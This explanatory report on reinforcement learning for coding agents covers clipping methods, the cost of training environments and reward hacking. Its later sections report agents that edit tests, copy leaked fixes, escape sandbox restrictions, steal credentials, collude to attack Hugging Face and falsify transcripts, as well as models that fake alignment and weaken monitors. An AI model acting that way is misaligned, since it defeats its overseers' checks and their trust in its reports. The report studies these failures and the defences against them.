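*GLM-5* corrects each token separately. Its developers save each token's probability at generation, so they don't have to keep old versions of the model to recalculate it. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(\rho_t)\,\hat{A}_t \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\big], \qquad f(\rho) = \begin{cases} \rho & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon_\ell < \rho < 1+\varepsilon_h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

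A later coding experiment with this method used limits of 0.2 and 4, so a token with a probability of 0.02 at generation would count only while its current probability was between 0.004 and 0.08. Unlike PPO's one-sided clipping, this method also ignores good tokens that have become much less likely, which loses some useful data but makes updates steadier.

GLM-5's developers also record which versions of the model produced each attempt. They discard an attempt when $w' - w_0$ exceeds a threshold, where $w_0$ is the oldest version involved and $w'$ is the current one. The longest attempts are the most likely to exceed the threshold, so a strict one could again leave too few of them. DeepSeek instead masks only the tokens that are too old.

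*GLM-5* reports that its token correction made training more stable, and Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. When they trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve mathematics problems with Python, ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, while GRPO with GLM-5's clipping stayed stable. The test was not independent, because the two lead authors were interns at GLM-5's developer.

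| Training | BeyondAIME (mathematics) | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 53.3% | 23.0% |
| Ordinary GRPO, last score before collapse | 54.8% | – |
| GRPO with GLM-5's clipping | 70.8% | 27.0% |
| One attempt per task, same clipping | 74.8% | 29.8% |

The clipped run could continue longer, which probably explains part of its lead in mathematics. The coding column has no result for ordinary GRPO, so it doesn't show how much clipping contributed.

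The method in the last row removes another source of delay. GRPO can't use any attempt until the whole group has finished, so quick attempts go stale before the slowest one ends. Hou and colleagues make one attempt per task and train on it as soon as it finishes. Without a group for comparison, their method needs a separate value model, as PPO does. GLM-5.2's developers adopted this method.

A fixed clipping range may not suit all data. *Stale but Stable* (2026) finds that updates become more brittle as data gets older, and narrows the range for the stalest tokens.

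### Who builds environments, and at what cost

Laboratories build some environments themselves, increasingly with their own agents, and buy others from specialist start-ups or data companies such as Surge and Mercor. In early 2026, Barber and Denain gathered prices for a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, with input from 18 people at start-ups and AI laboratories. The prices are rough because most deals are private.

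| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task with its checker | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Supplier's contract | Often six or seven figures per quarter |

Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much. The website figure comes from SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, which also reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of such copies. Two hundred would cost about $4 million, and OpenAI can reuse them for later models. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. OpenAI was projected to spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026, so environments are still a small part of the cost of training.

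Automatic construction costs far less, but the quality is less certain. VeriEnv's website copies cost $3.60 each, and OpenSWE environments cost about $20 each. One laboratory researcher told Barber and Denain that many AI-written copies of websites are too buggy to be useful. Suppliers said that managing experts and checking their work was harder than finding them. Buyers want tasks that a model solves at least 2% to 3% of the time.

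Open collections are free to download but can be expensive to store and run. SWE-Gym's 2,400 tasks need about 6 TB of disk images, while SWE-smith's 50,000 tasks share 295 GB. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reduced SWE-smith's environments to 13.5 GB by replacing containers with private directories and small Python installations. After reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 11.8% on SWE-bench Verified with this system and 12.4% with containers, a difference of three tasks. The method suits most Python projects, but tasks that need a customised operating system still require containers.

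## When agents learn to satisfy the check instead of the task

In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, hitting them repeatedly. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and never finished the race, yet it scored about 20% higher on average than human players. Earning the reward without doing what the developers intended is called reward hacking. Anthropic also uses the term "specification gaming" for models that satisfy the letter of their training but not its spirit.

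### How training turns an accident into a habit

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded actions more likely, whatever the developer had in mind. Let $h$ be the share of attempts that use a shortcut which always passes, and $p$ the probability that an honest attempt passes. The average reward is $\bar r = h + (1-h)p$. Before any division by the standard deviation, the advantage of a shortcut exceeds the average advantage of an honest attempt by

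$$(1-\bar r) - (p-\bar r) = 1-p$$

However rarely the agent takes it, a shortcut that always passes earns more reward on average than an honest attempt. The difference is 0.1 on a task that honest attempts solve 90% of the time and 1 on a task they can never solve, so hard and broken tasks teach shortcuts most strongly. GRPO gives rare successes extra weight, and a lone passing attempt gets that weight whether the agent repaired the function or tricked the test.

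Training can reinforce a shortcut only after an agent has taken it, but large systems make that likely. With DSec's 3 million sandboxes a day, a shortcut taken in one attempt in a million would occur about three times a day.

### Wrong tests, leaked answers and altered grading

An agent can pass without doing the work in several ways, and each needs a different remedy.

| Problem | Example in the `median` repair | Remedy |
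|---|---|---|
| Faulty verifier | The agent returns 2.5 for the list in the test and leaves the bug in place for other lists | Better tests |
| Leaked answer | The agent copies the correct line from a later version of the project | Limits on what the agent can read |
| Interference with grading | The agent changes the test so that it accepts 3 | Limits on what the agent can change |

Errors in contest tests and mistakes by model judges are also verifier faults, and they can lead to rewards for bad work even if the agent never looks for a shortcut.

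CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found examples of all three when it searched the logs of its own evaluations in 2025. Out of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini passed five with changes that would not have solved the problem in real use, such as disabling a check that the bug had triggered. OpenAI's o3 passed two after reading a newer version of the code. Several models edited tests, including o4-mini on eight tasks, but this never worked because the grader restored the original tests before grading. Successful cheating was relatively rare on most benchmarks, and failed attempts were much more common.

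Testing the finished files can't reveal whether an agent copied a leaked answer. If one agent works out the right line and another copies it, their files are identical, so any test gives both the same result, and only their trajectories differ. Training on that result therefore reinforces searching for answers as well as repairing code, and the rising reward looks like progress in either case.

DeepSeek saw such searches in its sandboxes. Huang and colleagues report that agents looked for leftover answers in the platform's files and communication channels, and looked outside the sandbox for reference solutions they were not supposed to use. After DeepSeek restricted access, one agent tried to get around the restrictions, which corrupted a filesystem and forced it to shut down.

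Other damage came from ordinary mistakes. One agent's overly broad file search crashed an operating-system kernel, and another ran a command whose endless output took up tens of gigabytes of storage. Huang and colleagues do not report how often any of this happened, so it is unclear how much it distorted training.

### Anthropic's study of hacking in production environments

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published on 21 November 2025, Anthropic investigated whether learning to cheat at coding changes a model's behaviour elsewhere. The study had 21 contributors, including some from the nonprofit Redwood Research, according to CyberScoop's *New research finds that Claude breaks bad*.

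The researchers started with a pretrained model and told it about the hacks, either by training it on synthetic documents that looked like ordinary articles and papers and described the hacks, or by putting hints in its instructions. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on real coding environments from Anthropic's production training in which the hacks worked.

At the point in training when the model learned to hack, it also began to misbehave on tests unrelated to the coding tasks. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious actors, tried to disrupt monitoring, framed colleagues and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers had it work on the study's own code, it wrote a weakened tool for detecting misbehaviour. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that the model attempted sabotage 12% of the time and that its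 detector was 65% as effective as a normal one.

Some of the misbehaviour appeared only in the model's reasoning. In one test, a hacking group offered to free the model from its restrictions in return for a back door into a customer's system. CyberScoop reports that the model refused after reasoning that the risk of being caught was too high.

The study tested several remedies. The results below come from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* and The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*.

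| Remedy | Effect on misalignment |
|---|---|
| Removing examples of hacking from the training data | No improvement |
| Safety training on chat-like prompts | Good behaviour in chat, continued misalignment in agent tasks |
| More varied safety training | Effective |
| Making the hacks impossible | Effective; when hacks failed half the time, the effect was roughly half as large |
| Telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable | Fell almost to the original level, though the model still hacked |
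| Strictly forbidding hacking during training | Rose |

Telling the model that hacking is acceptable is called inoculation prompting. The proposed explanation is that rewarding a model for breaking one rule makes it more likely to break others. If its instructions permit the hack, the reward doesn't reinforce disobedience. Anthropic says it already uses this method to train Claude, as a backstop for hacks it fails to detect.

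### Does hacking spread without hints?

Much of the criticism concerns the planted knowledge. In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) write that Anthropic reportedly had great difficulty getting Claude to discover hacks without documents or hints. They suggest that the documents may have taught the model to treat reward hacking as a single trait and associate it with a malicious character.

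To avoid this, they trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b on varied coding environments without telling them that hacks existed. Both models found many hacks and also used them in some unfamiliar environments. But both scored about zero on the six misalignment tests from Anthropic's study, except that Kimi sometimes failed the monitoring test, both before and after training. Telling the models that hacking was unsafe and unacceptable did not produce broader misalignment either.

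These models can become broadly misaligned, since both did after supervised training on bad examples. Yudelson and Ivanov acknowledge that their reinforcement learning may have been too weak, and nearly all their environments involved software engineering. One reader of their post says that several earlier private attempts to produce the effect also failed and went unpublished. If so, the published results make the effect look more consistent than it is.

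*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute using open models and CodeContests problems with three built-in hacks. In the test that produced the highest rates, the model works as a trading assistant and can invent a rule violation by a human manager to expand its own role. The table shows results for models that learned to hack. Where a cell has two figures, they come from separate runs.

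| Model | Source of knowledge | Overall misalignment | Monitoring test | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Hints | 4.0%, 4.3% | 1%, 2% | 18%, 18% |
| Olmo 32B | Hints | 6.4% | 7% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | Hints | 4.1% | 18% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B | Documents | 12.8%, 10.0% | 4%, 10% | 65%, 39% |
| Olmo 32B | Documents | 6.3%, 5.7% | 9%, 15% | 25%, 15% |

The rows with hints show the most misaligned runs, so typical results were lower. The high scores for Olmo 7B are also less conclusive, because the same model became slightly more misaligned in a control run where no hacks were possible. Two of the four models became more misaligned after reading the documents, before any reinforcement learning. Anthropic had not seen this in its own model, but it supports the suspicion that the documents themselves cause some of the misalignment.

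In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect in Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it hints and trained it on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so an honest solution could not pass. Hacking reached nearly 100%, and misalignment rose with it. The effect therefore did not require documents, although this model also had information about the hacks in advance.

Anthropic's follow-up, *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), had yet another result. The researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulated security exercises, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. The researchers found no sabotage of research, and the model appeared aligned where no grader or high score was in view, so ordinary behavioural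 tests would probably have missed the problem.

Reward hacking can evidently spread to new tasks that offer a score. The evidence that it also causes harm when there is nothing to gain is weaker and depends on the model and the set-up. No experiment has yet varied the model, the planted knowledge and the environments separately.

Agents can also take extreme steps to pass an evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by the evaluator METR and Redwood Research, examined OpenAI agents that were taking a security test in July 2026. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored. The incident happened during an evaluation, not training, and many of the agents had accidentally received impossible tasks.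 *Training a misaligned reward seeker* tentatively suggests that earlier reward hacking is a plausible risk factor for such incidents, because the model it trained carried out similar attacks in simulation and the version from before that training never did.

### Restricting what the agent can reach

Huawei's LEGO-RL trains coding agents on repository tasks. Du, Jiang and colleagues (*LEGO-RL*, 2026) list the failures they saw during development and the defence they adopted for each.

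| Failure | Rate before the defence | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the project's history | 4.6% to 20.5% | Reduce the history to one saved version while the agent works, and restore it for grading |
| Agent downloads the reference fix | 1.9% | A firewall that the agent can't modify |
| Agent edits test files | 2.4% to 19.4% | Withhold the tests until grading and undo any edits to them |
| Grader applies the reference fix itself | 2.5% | Remove the affected tasks |

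The first and third rates probably overstate cheating, since programmers often read a project's history and update its tests for good reasons. CAISI found that Claude Opus 4 read later changes to a project, but never the fix for the issue it was working on. The last failure can happen without misbehaviour, because the grader repairs the code and every attempt passes.

LEGO-RL raised Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score on SWE-bench Verified from 64.0% to 70.4% with one of its harnesses. That gain reflects the whole system, including careful task selection, so it doesn't show how much the defences contributed. Du and colleagues say their defences address the failures they observed and may not stop others.

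CAISI's finding that none of the edits to tests succeeded is the best evidence for restoring tests before grading. Hiding the tests also makes it harder to write code for particular test values, but it can't fix a test that accepts bad work.

Limiting network access also has a measurable effect. When the data company Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, where many benchmarks are stored, models' performance fell by about 15%, according to CAISI. But some tasks need a connection, and cutting it changed some verdicts in Amazon's grading tests. LEGO-RL avoids part of this problem by packaging everything the tests need in advance. DeepSeek gives each task a list of permitted services, though a permitted package service may hold a later version of the project that contains the fix.

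### Reviewing trajectories

Looking at the whole trajectory can show that an agent copied its answer. CAISI had language models search its logs using a rubric with examples of known tricks, and people then confirmed each case of successful cheating. CAISI warns that the search may have missed some cases.

Agents don't always say when they are cheating. Yudelson and Ivanov found that GPT-OSS-120b often wrote "let's cheat" before a hack, whereas Kimi K2.5 never said so explicitly. In Golechha and colleagues' experiments, a stronger KL penalty made Olmo 32B more likely to hack without mentioning it in its reasoning. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, so a reviewer needs logs that the agent can't alter.

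A developer who uses review in training has to decide what to do with a suspicious attempt. Suppose the reviewer catches a share $d$ of shortcuts and gives them a reward of 0. A shortcut then earns $1-d$ on average, and its lead over an honest attempt becomes

$$1-d-p$$

SearchArt requires its auditor to detect 95% of shortcuts. Even at that rate, shortcuts would be rewarded more often than honest attempts on any task that honest attempts solve less than 5% of the time. Buyers of environments accept tasks that hard.

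The average also doesn't show how catch rates differ between shortcuts. If the reviewer always catches one kind and never catches another, training suppresses the first and fully rewards the second. The share of flagged attempts then falls, which looks like success, but the agent may only have learned to use shortcuts the reviewer misses.

Dropping suspicious attempts from the data is even less effective. It stops the shortcuts that are caught from earning a reward, but it doesn't make hacking less likely, and any shortcuts that are missed still count as ordinary successes. In Anthropic's study, removing the examples of hacking did not prevent misalignment. Mowshowitz explains that enough other evidence of hacking remained in the data to have the same effect. For instance, an attempt may include a long search for a way to cheat before the agent passes honestly.

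### Changing the training prompt

Inoculation prompting requires no detector, but it doesn't stop the hacking and can even speed it up. The model still practices shortcuts during training instead of the intended skill. The method is also hard to use on tasks where cheating would do real damage. Oliver Habryka, whose criticism Mowshowitz quotes, points out that a developer can't simply tell a model that hacking is fine on crucial tasks.

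The evidence that training with a permissive prompt prevents wider misalignment is mixed. In Jose and Stastny's experiments, models that learned to hack under such a prompt scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to hack. Jose and Stastny also report that Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit in the models they tested. In earlier experiments with supervised training, Anthropic found that it is hard to predict which prompt will work, and that longer training sometimes weakens the effect.

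Jose and Stastny tried to give the model the same permission before reinforcement learning, through about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke favourably of hacking, even under challenge. But after learning to hack, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on misalignment in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents. If the documents made no difference, the chance that all four would score above all five is

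$$1\Big/\binom{9}{4} = \frac{1}{126} \approx 0.8\%$$

A model's stated view of hacking is therefore a poor guide to what it will learn from being rewarded for it.

A permissive prompt may also hide bad behaviour instead of preventing it. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, argue that training with a fixed prompt can teach a model to behave a certain way only when that prompt or a similar one is present. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) raises the same concern about common remedies for misalignment. A model could then pass every test that omits the training prompt and still misbehave when a user's instructions resemble it.
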